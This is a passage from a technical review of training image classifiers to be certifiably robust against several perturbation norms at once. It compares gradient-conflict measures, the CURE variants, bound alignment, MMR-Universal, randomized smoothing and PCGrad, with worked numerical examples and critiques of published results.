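Real gradients are not spread evenly over all directions, so the cosines of unrelated losses may scatter more widely than 1/√n. The same-loss cosine in step 4 shows how noisy the gradients are. Suppose each batch gradient is the gradient over the whole training set plus independent noise three times as long. Two batches of the same loss then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Two losses whose full gradients point in exactly opposite directions have a cosine of only about −0.1 on separate batches, which would look like a weak conflict without the same-loss cosine for comparison.

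One can correct for this by dividing the average cosine between the two losses' gradients, computed on separate batches, by the square root of the product of the two baselines. With baselines of 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.4 for l2, the square root is 0.2, so a measured cosine of −0.06 corresponds to about −0.3 between the full gradients. The correction is unreliable when a baseline is close to zero.

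Separate batches are needed only for this correction. When both losses use the same images, their gradients share some noise, which usually raises the cosine. The same-batch cosine describes the next training step, while the corrected cosine describes the losses themselves.

### One batch or a whole epoch

*RAMP* (2024) compares weight changes over a whole epoch instead of batch gradients. To measure the conflict between ordinary and adversarial training, it runs an epoch of each from the same starting weights and computes the cosine between the two weight changes layer by layer.

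An epoch averages out most of the batch noise. On CIFAR-10, an epoch has 391 steps with batches of 128 images. If the full gradient stayed constant, it would add up to 391 times its length over the epoch, while independent noise would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. In the example above, where the noise is three times as long as the gradient, the same-loss cosine would then be about 0.98 over an epoch, compared with 0.1 for single batches.

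But the gradient changes during the epoch. After the first few steps the two copies have different weights, and each computes its later gradients at points the other never visits. Two losses may conflict at the starting weights and still produce epoch updates that agree, or the reverse. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, adds a similar component to both updates and raises their cosine even if the losses conflict. The epoch cosine is therefore a poor substitute for the batch cosine, and a method such as PCGrad, which acts on gradients at every step, needs the batch cosine.

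### The measure mu

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, combine direction and length in a single number. They compute it for the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_c, and that of the adversarial loss, g_a, so it too concerns clean-robust conflict:

mu = |g_c| × |g_a| × (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

They prove an upper limit on mu that grows with the square of the attack radius. For a small perturbation e, the adversarial gradient is roughly g_c + He, where H records how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each input value. Substituting this into the definition gives:

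mu ≈ ½ × [ |He|² − (|g_c| − |g_a|)² ]

The first term is at most a constant times the squared Euclidean length of e, and the second can only reduce the total. For l2 attacks, the upper limit is therefore proportional to the squared radius. For l-infinity attacks on inputs of d numbers, Xue and colleagues give a limit proportional to d² times the squared radius. A factor of d would be enough, because the squared length of e is a sum of d terms, each at most the squared radius. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that mu rises. The constant also depends on the weights, which differ between networks trained at different radii.

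The experimental evidence that mu grows with the radius comes from a small problem. Xue and colleagues trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to distinguish the digits one and two, using l-infinity radii from 0.05 to 0.3. The worst perturbation has an exact formula for this classifier, so a weak attack can't distort the result. As the radius grew, mu rose almost quadratically, and accuracy fell on both perturbed and unperturbed images. They conclude that the conflict harms accuracy, but a larger radius also makes the task harder, which could lower accuracy and make the gradients larger whatever their directions.

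Length alone can raise mu. If both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, mu is 0.5. If both lengths triple and the directions stay the same, mu is 4.5. It can even rank two cases the wrong way round:

| Length of each gradient | Cosine | Inner product | mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The first pair agrees strongly and has the larger mu. Multiplying both losses by 2 would also multiply mu by 4 without changing how much the gradients conflict. Mu is better understood as a rough sign of whether training has settled, since it is small when either gradient is close to zero. Xue and colleagues designed it to reflect the convergence of both losses as well as their agreement.

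For the digit classifier, *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* also plots the two lengths and the cosine term separately, which is more informative than plotting mu alone, as it does for the CIFAR networks. The paper's own training method, which projects gradients, kept mu lower than ordinary adversarial training did, but without the separate plots one can't tell whether the angle or the lengths changed. The published version (2025) attributes large swings in mu between epochs 60 and 90 of one run to a high learning rate, so mu also depends on training settings.

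### Fine-tuning as an indirect test

Some studies look for conflict between norms by training on one attack and measuring the change in robustness against another. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network, already trained against l-infinity attacks, on l1 attacks for one epoch. The network lost much of its l-infinity robustness. They show the size of that loss only in a bar chart, but report that one epoch of their own method kept 28% more union robustness than l1 fine-tuning did.

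They measured accuracy on the training images, so the drop is not a failure to generalize to new ones. Forgetting could still explain it, because an epoch of l1 training does not reward l-infinity robustness. A second comparison makes it less likely that forgetting explains the whole drop. E-AT (Croce and Hein, 2022) picks l1 or l-infinity attacks at random during training. A model trained with E-AT also lost a lot of l-infinity robustness in one epoch, even though its training still included l-infinity attacks, and ended with 14% less union robustness than one trained with RAMP.

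*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, the study in which training on pixel attacks reduced robustness to pixel attacks, extends this kind of test to eleven attacks, three based on the norms and eight others such as snow, fog and JPEG compression. In its full matrix, each row corresponds to three epochs of training on one attack, and each entry is the resulting change in accuracy against one of the eleven. The main text gives the sum of all entries as −0.355, but the matrix in the appendix adds up to −1.578, and the paper does not explain the difference.

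Neither total is evidence that the norms conflict. In the appendix matrix, the rows for training on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks add up to +0.303, +0.198 and +0.579, so training on each raised robustness overall. The negative total comes from the other attacks, especially a wood-grain pattern (−1.189) and JPEG compression (−0.991).

The matrix shows one case of harm between norms. Training on l2 attacks reduced l-infinity robustness, while training on l-infinity attacks improved l2 robustness. Gradient conflict can't by itself explain this asymmetry, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. From the same weights, a small gradient descent step on the l2 loss changes the l-infinity loss by the same amount as a step on the l-infinity loss, with the same learning rate, changes the l2 loss. The opposite effects must come from something else, such as the length of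 the training or the difference between loss and accuracy. The starting weights may also have differed, since the paper describes the fine-tuning runs as sequential.

The same study derives a bound that shows how long training can do damage without any conflict. Let g be the gradient of the average robust loss over two attacks, and ψ the angle between g and the gradient of the attack used for fine-tuning. For small steps, the average loss is certain to fall only if the distance the weights travel is less than:

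2 × |g| × cos ψ / λ

Here λ is the largest curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its slope can change as the weights move. With |g| = 1, cos ψ = 0.5 and λ = 20, the safe distance is 0.05. Beyond that, the average loss may rise even though the first step lowered it. An epoch has hundreds of steps, so it could easily overshoot this distance. A useful control is to repeat the test with a much smaller learning rate. If the harm to the other norm disappears, overshooting was the more likely cause.

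Jiang and Singh also use accuracy to decide which two norms to treat as the main conflict. They train one network per norm, test each against its own attack, and choose the two norms with the lowest accuracy. At radii of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity, the pair is l1 and l-infinity. *RAMP* reports that reducing the l-infinity radius to 2/255 changes the pair to l1 and l2, while raising the l2 radius to 1.5 instead changes it to l2 and l-infinity. The rule finds the strongest attacks, which may well be the ones that conflict most, but it does not compare gradients. The choice of pair also matters for certified training, because Jiang and colleagues call identifying the dominant pair the key requirement and cite *RAMP* for the claim that trade-offs between norms are highly asymmetric.

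### Gradient lengths, and the missing cosine

In *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) measured only the lengths of the gradients for each norm. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks and plotted the length of the last layer's gradient over the final three epochs (1,173 batches). The l1 gradients were the longest and varied the most, and the l-infinity gradients were longer than the l2 gradients. They attribute the instability of the l1 loss to their l1 attack, which changes few pixels at a time and often fails.

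These lengths are only a rough guide to whether one norm's gradient would dominate the sum. The l1, l2 and l-infinity curves appear to come from separate training runs, so each describes a network with different weights. They also cover only one layer and use adversarial losses instead of certified ones.

Xiao and colleagues' analysis of linear regression gives another reason to measure at many points in training. The l-infinity loss has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and the l1 loss has one wherever two weights have the same absolute value. The gradient jumps at a kink, so a tiny change in the weights can noticeably change the cosine. Robust training of a linear model tends to push the weights towards these kinks.

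None of these studies reports the cosine between the gradients of two norms' certified losses. Jiang and colleagues report accuracies for CURE, but not the angle between its l-infinity and l2 gradients. The performance of CURE's single-norm networks is therefore only indirect evidence that the two losses conflict during its training, and the size of any conflict is unknown.

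## Combining the losses without projecting gradients

The simplest ways to train for two norms are to add the losses, to use the larger one, or to divide the images between the norms. All three leave the gradients unaltered. Gradient projection adds computation and settings to tune, so it is worth using only if it does better than these methods.

### A sum, a maximum and a split batch

Jiang and colleagues took all three from adversarial training and adapted them as versions of CURE. L∞ and L2 below are the certified-training losses for the two norms.

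CURE-Joint is scalarization, a fixed weighted sum:

Joint loss = (1 − α) × L∞ + α × L2

The right weights can resolve a gradient conflict without projection. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1), equal weights lowered only the first loss. With a weight of α = 0.6 on the second loss, the combined gradient is (0, 1), and a small gradient descent step lowers both losses equally. Any α between 1/2 and 2/3 lowers both. Such a range exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but it shifts as the gradients change during training, while α stays fixed.

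Jiang and colleagues use α = 0.5, which they chose after a test on MNIST at the smaller radii. As α rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, union certified accuracy was 96.9%, 95.6%, 97.1%, 95.8% and 2.0%. The last figure is for training on l2 alone. The differences among the other four look more like variation between runs than an effect of α.

CURE-Max uses the larger loss for each image:

Max loss = max(L∞, L2)

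In CURE-Max, each image contributes the gradient of only one norm, but the gradients of different images can still oppose each other. An image switches norms when its other loss becomes larger, so the weighting adjusts automatically. The weakness of CURE-Max is that a norm with loose bounds can dominate training. For example, if an image's bound difference is 0.5 for l-infinity and −1 for l2, its losses are 0.97 and 0.31, and the l2 loss does not affect its gradient.

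CURE-Random splits each batch at random into two halves and uses one norm on each:

Random loss = L∞ on one half + L2 on the other half

On average, CURE-Random's gradient points the same way as CURE-Joint's at α = 0.5, so the conflict between the two losses is the same. It is noisier because each norm's gradient comes from half as many images. Both methods add the same regularization penalty on absolute weights, but only CURE-Joint halves the two robust losses. If each loss is an average over its images, the penalty is therefore relatively weaker in CURE-Random.

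CURE-Random trains much faster than the other two. On MNIST, an epoch on one Nvidia A40 graphics processor took 101 seconds, compared with 147 for CURE-Max and 155 for CURE-Joint. Training for l-infinity alone took 89 seconds. CURE-Max is only slightly faster than CURE-Joint because it must compute both losses to find the larger one.

### Results at two sets of radii

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, with certified accuracy in the last three columns. The union also covers l1, which none of these methods trains on.

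| l-infinity radius | Method | Accuracy on unperturbed images | l-infinity | l2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | l-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| | CURE-Joint | 51.3 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| | CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| | CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 2/255 | l-infinity only | 79.2 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| | CURE-Joint | 79.4 | 56.2 | 68.1 | 56.2 |
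| | CURE-Max | 77.6 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 60.0 |
| | CURE-Random | 78.4 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 58.9 |

At the larger radii, all three methods have far higher union accuracy than training for l-infinity alone. CURE-Max stays closest to the l-infinity network, which is expected if the l-infinity loss, with its much wider box, is the larger one on most images. CURE-Random has the highest union accuracy, but it beats CURE-Joint by only 26 of the 1,000 test images. Jiang and colleagues report one figure per method, without the spread over repeated runs.

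On MNIST at the larger radii, union accuracy is 38.5% with l-infinity training, 46.5% with CURE-Max, and 50.3% with both CURE-Joint and CURE-Random. The published results for CURE-Joint and CURE-Random are identical in all five columns, which is unlikely for two separate runs, so one row may be a copying error.

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, none of the three methods improves on the union accuracy of plain l-infinity training. CURE-Max falls short by three images, CURE-Random by 14 and CURE-Joint by 41. For every method in that half of the table, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of l-infinity accuracy, so only a gain in l-infinity accuracy can raise it. CURE-Joint gained 0.8 points in l2 accuracy, which didn't help its union accuracy, and lost 4.1 points in l-infinity accuracy.

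It is less obvious why the l-infinity network is already robust in l2 at the smaller radii. If both networks spread their reliance over the input in the same way, the shapes of the balls suggest that l-infinity robustness should carry over to l2 more easily at the larger radii. For a score that depends equally on only k input values, an l-infinity attacker can lower the score by an amount proportional to k times the l-infinity radius, and an l2 attacker by an amount proportional to √k times the l2 radius. The l-infinity attack is therefore stronger when k exceeds the square of the ratio of the l2 radius to the l-infinity radius. That threshold is about 254 of the 3,072 input values at the larger radii and about 1,016 at the smaller ones, so the l-infinity attack is stronger for a wider range of k at the larger radii.

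The networks must therefore differ, unless the verifier's l2 bounds are too loose at the larger radius. One plausible cause is that l-infinity training shrinks the absolute values of the weights, which can drive many of them to zero. The larger radius and much wider box probably strengthen this effect. A network that relies on few input values is more vulnerable to l2 attacks. Training at one radius with both box sizes would test this explanation.

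Training for several norms can help even when the radii are small. Jiang and colleagues used the same small radii on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and the l-infinity network was certified on 26.4% of images in l-infinity but only 14.8% in the union. CURE-Max raised the union figure to 22.6%, CURE-Joint to 26.0% and CURE-Random to 27.0%. All three also had slightly higher l-infinity accuracy than the l-infinity network, between 26.8% and 28.4%, so these figures show no sign that training on l2 as well harmed l-infinity robustness.

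### Splitting the union error

The two-part split of the union error that Jiang and colleagues use follows from counting images. Call the two norms r and q. Every image that counts towards the union error either fails in r, or is robust in r and fails in q. No image belongs to both groups, so their shares add up:

union error = error in r + share of images robust in r that fail in q

For this to hold, "robust in r" must mean that the network is right for every perturbation in the r ball. Jiang and colleagues describe the second group correctly in words, but their formula requires only that the network be right for some perturbation in the r ball. Almost any correctly classified image meets that condition, because the unperturbed image is in the ball. As a result, the formula double-counts images that fail in both norms.

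Suppose a network classifies ten unperturbed images correctly, and six are robust in both norms and four in neither. The union error is 40%. The two parts are 40% and 0% with "for all", but 40% and 40% with "there exists", which add up to 80%. If eight images failed in both norms, that sum would be 160%.

The corrected split shows where the union error comes from in the CIFAR-10 results at the larger radii. r is each network's weakest norm, and the second part counts images that pass in that norm but fail in at least one of the other two. An image counts as failing if the verifier could not certify it.

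| Method | Error in the weakest norm (%) | Pass there, fail elsewhere (%) | Union error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 96.2 | 0.3 | 96.5 |
| CURE-Joint | 76.1 | 2.5 | 78.6 |
| CURE-Max | 80.5 | 2.7 | 83.2 |
| CURE-Random | 72.0 | 4.0 | 76.0 |

The second part is small for every method, because images that pass in the weakest norm nearly always pass in the others. Almost all the room for improvement is in the weakest norm, which is l-infinity for CURE-Joint and l2 for CURE-Max and CURE-Random.

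### Theorem 4.2 and its gap

Jiang and colleagues base their next technique, bound alignment, on an upper limit for the union error, which they call Theorem 4.2. For two classes it reads:

union error − lowest possible error in r ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + average of φ(d_r × d_q / λ) over images certified in r

The function φ is a loss that training can minimize in place of the number of errors, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). The excess loss is the network's average φ minus the lowest possible average, and ψ⁻¹ converts it into excess error. The terms d_r and d_q are the bound differences for the two norms, and λ is any positive number.

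The last term limits the second part of the split. An image certified in r has a negative d_r. If it is also certified in q, d_q is negative too, so the product is positive and φ can be small. If it is not certified in q, the product is zero or negative and φ is at least 1, so the image counts at least once.

As written, however, the theorem is false. A counterexample has two inputs, −1 and +1, whose labels match their signs. The classifier's score is −1 at the first input and +1 at the second, but it changes sign 0.1 away from each. With a radius of 0.2 in both norms, an attacker can fool the classifier on both inputs, so its union error is 100%. A classifier that uses the sign of the input makes no errors even under these attacks, so the lowest possible union error is zero. The left side is therefore 1. On the right, the hinge loss is zero on both unperturbed inputs, so the excess loss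 is zero. No input is certified, so the last term is also zero.

The argument mistakenly uses the excess loss on unperturbed inputs to limit the error on perturbed inputs. Jiang and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 analysis of accuracy and robustness by Zhang and colleagues, but the step they borrowed applies to ordinary classification error.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. Whenever IBP fails to certify an image, at least one bound difference is zero or more, so the IBP loss is at least ln 2. The share of images not certified in r is therefore at most the average IBP loss for r divided by ln 2. Adding the theorem's last term gives an upper limit on the union certified error for the two norms. This version needs bounds that cover each entire ball, which CURE's small training boxes do not provide.

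Even when corrected, the theorem supports large safety margins in both norms rather than similar bound differences. Differences of −1 and −5 are less similar than −1 and −1, but they usually give a lower φ because their product is 5 rather than 1. Bound alignment is better regarded as a heuristic, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

### Bound alignment

The alignment loss compares the pattern of bound differences across classes in the two norms. For each batch, the computation goes as follows:

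1. For each image and each norm, list the bound difference for every class, with zero for the right class.
2. Turn each list into positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of every entry and dividing by the total (a softmax).
3. Keep only the images whose propagated box is certified in one chosen norm. Jiang and colleagues name this norm inconsistently, as r in the definition and q in the algorithm.
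4. For each remaining image, compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its two lists, p and s. This is the sum over classes of p × ln(p/s), and it is zero only when the lists are identical.
5. Average the divergences, multiply by a weight η, and add the result to the CURE-Max loss.

Suppose an image in a two-class problem has a bound difference of −1 for l-infinity, so it is certified for that norm, and +1 for l2, so it is not certified for that one. The lists are (0, −1) and (0, 1). After the softmax they are about (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and the divergence is about 0.46. Reducing the divergence pushes the l2 difference down towards certification. As the formula stands, it also pushes the l-infinity difference up, because moving either list towards the other reduces the divergence. CURE-Max does not counteract this, since it uses only the l2 loss on this image.

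On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, adding bound alignment to CURE-Max raised union certified accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6% and l2 certified accuracy from 19.5% to 25.4%. Certified l-infinity accuracy barely changed, going from 33.9% to 33.8%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 51.5% to 50.2%.

Most of this gain came from l2, the weakest norm. The error in l2 fell by 5.9 points, and the share of images that pass in l2 but fail in another norm fell by 0.9 points. With the error split by l-infinity instead, the share of images certified in l-infinity but not in the union fell from 17.1% to 10.2%. Both splits fit the intended effect of extending certification to l2 on images already certified in l-infinity.

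The gain of 68 images in 1,000 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, though it could partly be due to variation between training runs. The gain may also be inflated because Jiang and colleagues chose η = 2.0 after it gave the best union accuracy among five values in this same CIFAR-10 setting.

CURE-Random is a stronger baseline than CURE-Max because it reached 24.0% without alignment and its epochs take about two-thirds as long. The published ablation adds alignment only to CURE-Max, so it doesn't show whether alignment would also improve CURE-Random. The same question applies to the full method, CURE-Scratch, which combines alignment with gradient projection.

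### Certified robustness by other routes

Croce and Hein used a training penalty called MMR-Universal to obtain guarantees for several norms five years before CURE. Jiang and colleagues do not cite MMR-Universal.

MMR-Universal needs neither an attack nor a propagated box. A ReLU network is exactly linear within a region around each input, so one can compute the distance to a boundary of that region, or to the boundary between two classes, with a simple formula. If the right class leads another by a margin m, and v is the gradient of that margin with respect to the input, the distance to the class boundary is m divided by the dual norm of v (its largest absolute entry for l1, the sum of its absolute entries for l-infinity). For each boundary, MMR-Universal adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

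λ1 × max(0, 1 − l1 distance/γ1) + λ∞ × max(0, 1 − l-infinity distance/γ∞)

The target distances are γ1 and γ∞, and the weights are λ1 and λ∞. The penalty covers all the class boundaries and a chosen number of the nearest region boundaries.

With m = 2 and v = (1, 0.5, 0.5), the l1 distance is 2 and the l-infinity distance is 1. If both targets are 1.5, the l1 penalty is zero and only the l-infinity penalty affects the gradient. Once a norm's distance reaches its target, its penalty has no gradient to conflict with the other's, whereas an IBP loss keeps a small gradient even after certification. The two penalties can still conflict when both distances are below their targets.

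MMR-Universal has no l2 penalty because the l1 and l-infinity distances imply an l2 guarantee. When the l1 distance is a whole multiple of the l-infinity distance, the guaranteed l2 radius is the square root of their product. In this example, the guaranteed radius is √2, about 1.41, while the true l2 distance to the class boundary is about 1.63.

In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal reached 35.4% union certified accuracy, while none of the ten other training methods exceeded 2.0%. However, it reduced accuracy on unperturbed images to 53.0%, from 76.7% with ordinary training. We cannot use these figures to rank MMR-Universal against CURE, because CURE's smaller CIFAR-10 setting has an l2 radius 2.5 times as large and an l1 radius a quarter as large.

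Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. The classifier runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the winning class has probability p, no l2 perturbation smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 1 and p = 0.9, this bound is about 1.28. Since p has to be estimated from a sample, typically 100,000 noisy copies, there is a small chance that the certificate is false.

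In 2023, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues extended smoothing to l1 and l2 together in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*. Gaussian noise is best for l2 and uniform noise for l1, so they certify each image once with each kind of noise. If both votes give the same label, they keep the larger certified radius in each norm. If one vote is too close to call, they use the other, and if the labels differ, the classifier abstains. They train the network on the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise, with a KL penalty that keeps its predictions similar under the sum and under each kind of noise alone. This training has no separate robust loss for each norm, so the conflict between norms in CURE-Joint does not arise in the same form.

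At about 45% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, was 0.823 in l1 and 0.769 in l2. The best baseline had 0.762 in both. Most of the l1 gain came from the extra certificate rather than the training, since the same network had an average l1 radius of 0.769 when certified with Gaussian noise alone.

The combination rule also weakens the guarantee, because a perturbation inside the larger radius but outside the smaller one may change one of the two votes and make the classifier abstain. Nandi and colleagues report no union accuracy and do not test l-infinity. An l2 guarantee would need a radius of 1.74, more than twice their average radius, to cover CURE's l-infinity ball at 8/255.

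### Merging weights and changing the optimizer

Another option is to train a separate copy of the network for each norm and merge the weights. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy on l-infinity attacks and another on l2 attacks. A third set of weights is a moving average of the two. Late in training, both copies restart from these merged weights, by default every five epochs. The final classifier is a single network.

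If two copies of a model start from the same weights and each takes one step of plain gradient descent on its own loss, averaging their weights gives the same result as one step on the averaged loss. Any advantage over scalarization must therefore come from letting the copies train separately for longer. In a three-copy version that also trains on unperturbed images, merging every epoch lowered both accuracy on those images and l2 robustness.

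Wang and colleagues report a "union" score of 55.67% for a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, against 52.53% for the best competing method. But this score is the average of the accuracies under l-infinity and l2 attacks, 46.24% and 65.09%. True union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, cannot exceed the lower of the two, 46.24%. The corresponding limit for the competing method is 46.08%, so the reported lead of about three points may be much smaller in true union accuracy, or absent. These figures all measure accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

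The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how gradients from different norms combine in an update. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Muon, a recent optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon accumulates gradients over recent steps, then rescales the result so that the update has equal strength in all its principal directions. When they trained for several norms, they randomly chose either l-infinity or l1 attacks for each batch, so the accumulated gradient mixed the two.

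This rescaling could help a norm with small gradients, but it does not remove conflict. If the l-infinity gradient has strength 10 in one direction and the l1 gradient has strength 0.1 in another, Muon gives both directions strength 1. If the two gradients have strengths 10 and −9.9 along the same direction, they nearly cancel, and Muon can enlarge the remaining 0.1 to 1. Yan and colleagues did not measure the angle between the norms' gradients, so it is unclear which case is more common.

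Muon has mixed results compared with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimizer for adversarial training. The table gives accuracy (%) under attack in the union of l-infinity, l2 and l1, at the checkpoint Yan and colleagues selected for l-infinity robustness.

| Network and data | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.37 | 39.27 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.74 | 37.89 |
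| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.51 | 39.15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.17 | 16.21 |

Muon's clearest advantage is on the largest of the three CIFAR-10 networks in the table, but it depends on stopping early. By the end of training, that network's union accuracy was 33.26% with SGD but had fallen to 11.10% with Muon, because its l1 robustness collapsed. On WideResNet-34-10, sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes do little harm, reached 40.64%, higher than both SGD and Muon. It is slower because it computes two gradients per step.

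Yan and colleagues also prove that Muon limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, and they use that limit to derive a condition for robustness in all three norms. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000 per layer, and the condition multiplies the limits of all the layers. No realistic network could meet this condition, so the theorem gives no useful certificate at these settings.

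## How gradient projection works, step by step

Gradient projection changes an update that points against another update. PCGrad, a widely used projection rule, works on the gradients of two or more losses at every training step, so it could work directly on an l-infinity and an l2 loss. RAMP and CURE use a different rule, GP, which works on the weight changes from whole epochs of natural and robust training.

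### PCGrad with two losses

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". They designed it for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and each task has its own loss. For two losses with gradients A and B, a training step goes as follows:

1. Compute A and B at the same weights.
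2. If their inner product A·B is zero or positive, leave both unchanged.
3. If it is negative, replace A with A′ and B with B′, using the original gradients on the right-hand side of both formulas:

A′ = A − (A·B / |B|²) × B

B′ = B − (A·B / |A|²) × A

4. Add the two gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer.

The subtraction removes the part of A that lies along B, which leaves A′ at a right angle to B. A small step down A′ therefore lowers the first loss and leaves the second almost unchanged.

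In the earlier example with gradients A = (3, 1) and B = (−2, 1), the inner product is −5 and the squared lengths are 10 and 5. PCGrad gives A′ = A + B = (1, 2) and B′ = B + 0.5 × A = (−0.5, 1.5), which add up to (0.5, 3.5). Descending this sum with a step size of 0.01 lowers the first loss by 0.05 and the second by 0.025. Descending the plain sum lowered the first loss by the same amount but left the second unchanged.

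The PCGrad sum equals 1.5 × A + 2 × B, a weighted sum of the original gradients in which the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. In CURE-Joint's notation, this corresponds to α = 2/3.5, about 0.57, which is between 1/2 and 2/3, the range that lowers both losses. PCGrad thus does what a well-chosen α would do, but it recomputes the weights at every step.

Projection is related to reweighting. With any number of losses, PCGrad only adds positive multiples of the original gradients, so its update is always a weighted sum of them with no negative weights. Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026), in *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients*, however, treat the two as independent strategies, with reweighting for gradients of unequal size and projection for gradients that point in opposing directions.

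PCGrad also changes the length of the step. Its sum (0.5, 3.5) has a length of 3.54, compared with 2.24 for the plain sum. If A and B are equally long, PCGrad lengthens the step by a factor of 1 plus the absolute cosine. Some of its effect under plain gradient descent could therefore come from an effectively higher learning rate.

Yu and colleagues note that PCGrad works with any gradient-based optimizer, but an optimizer can reintroduce the conflict. Adam, which CURE uses, divides the recent average gradient for each weight by that gradient's typical size. On the first step this leaves only the signs, so both the plain sum (1, 2) and the PCGrad sum (0.5, 3.5) become (1, 1), and descending (1, 1) raises the second loss. Later steps depend on past gradients, but in general PCGrad removes the conflict from the gradient and not necessarily from Adam's change to the weights.

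If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and the weights stop moving. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because batch noise keeps the cosine of the angle between the gradients from being exactly −1. But a cosine near −1 still leaves little of either gradient, with each keeping about 14% of its length at −0.99.

### Three or more losses

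With more than two losses, PCGrad copies each gradient and compares the copy with the other losses' original gradients one at a time, in random order. Whenever the current version of the copy has a negative inner product with one of these gradients, PCGrad subtracts the copy's component along that gradient. After all the comparisons, it adds up the copies.

The order matters because a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose three losses have these gradients:

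- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (−1, 1, 1)
- C = (0, −2, 1)

Comparing A with B first gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which conflicts with C. Removing that conflict gives (0.67, 0.20, 0.40), which conflicts slightly with B again. Comparing A with C first changes nothing, because the two are at a right angle. The comparison with B then gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which conflicts with C. In both orders, the final gradient conflicts with the gradient that PCGrad checked first, even though a step that lowers all three losses exists.

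A fixed order would favour whichever loss came last. Shuffling the order spreads that advantage among the losses over many steps, but a single step can still raise one of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* that PCGrad depends heavily on the random order in practice, which they take as a sign that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. This dependence on order would affect anyone who applied PCGrad to l1, l2 and l-infinity losses together, but not the pair of norms that CURE trains on.

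### PCGrad on the linear example

PCGrad cannot make the linear classifier with one strong feature and 100 weak ones robust to both l-infinity and l1 perturbations, because no choice of weights makes both margins positive. The l-infinity margin is 0.8a − 10b and the l1 margin is 10b − a, where a is the strong feature's weight and b is the weight of each weak feature.

Suppose training raises the sum of the two margins, starting from a = 1 and b = 0.1. The gradients of the two margins nearly cancel. Their plain sum is −0.2 for the strong weight and 0 for each of the 100 weak weights. PCGrad changes the l-infinity gradient to −0.1 for the strong weight and −0.01 for each weak weight, and the l1 gradient to about −0.122 and −0.0098. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

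| Rule | Change in a | Change in each b | Change in l-infinity margin | Change in l1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.200 | 0 | −0.160 | +0.200 |
| PCGrad | −0.222 | −0.0198 | +0.020 | +0.024 |

The plain sum raises the l1 margin but lowers the l-infinity margin, while PCGrad raises both a little. PCGrad does this by shrinking all the weights almost evenly, a by 22% and b by 20%. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so only the ratio of a to b matters for robustness. The PCGrad step lowers that ratio from 10 to about 9.7, but l-infinity certification requires a ratio above 12.5. The l-infinity margin rises from −0.20 to −0.18 only because the weights are smaller.

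PCGrad removes the conflict from the step, but the two requirements remain as incompatible as before. Plain gradient descent on the summed logistic loss also shrinks all the weights, and it raises both margins here without any projection.

PCGrad can also slow training down when a solution does exist. With an l1 radius of 1.5 instead of 2, the l1 margin is 10b − 0.5a and starts at 0.5, so it can fall somewhat and still be positive. Each unit of step size along the plain sum of the gradients raises the l-infinity margin by 0.24 and lowers the l1 margin by 0.15. After about 0.83 units, the l-infinity margin reaches zero and the l1 margin is still 0.375. PCGrad raises both margins, by 0.072 and 0.055 per unit, and needs about 2.8 units to bring the l-infinity margin to zero. Union accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, so a rule that prevents either margin from falling can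 exclude steps that safely reduce one margin to raise the other faster.

### MGDA and CAGrad

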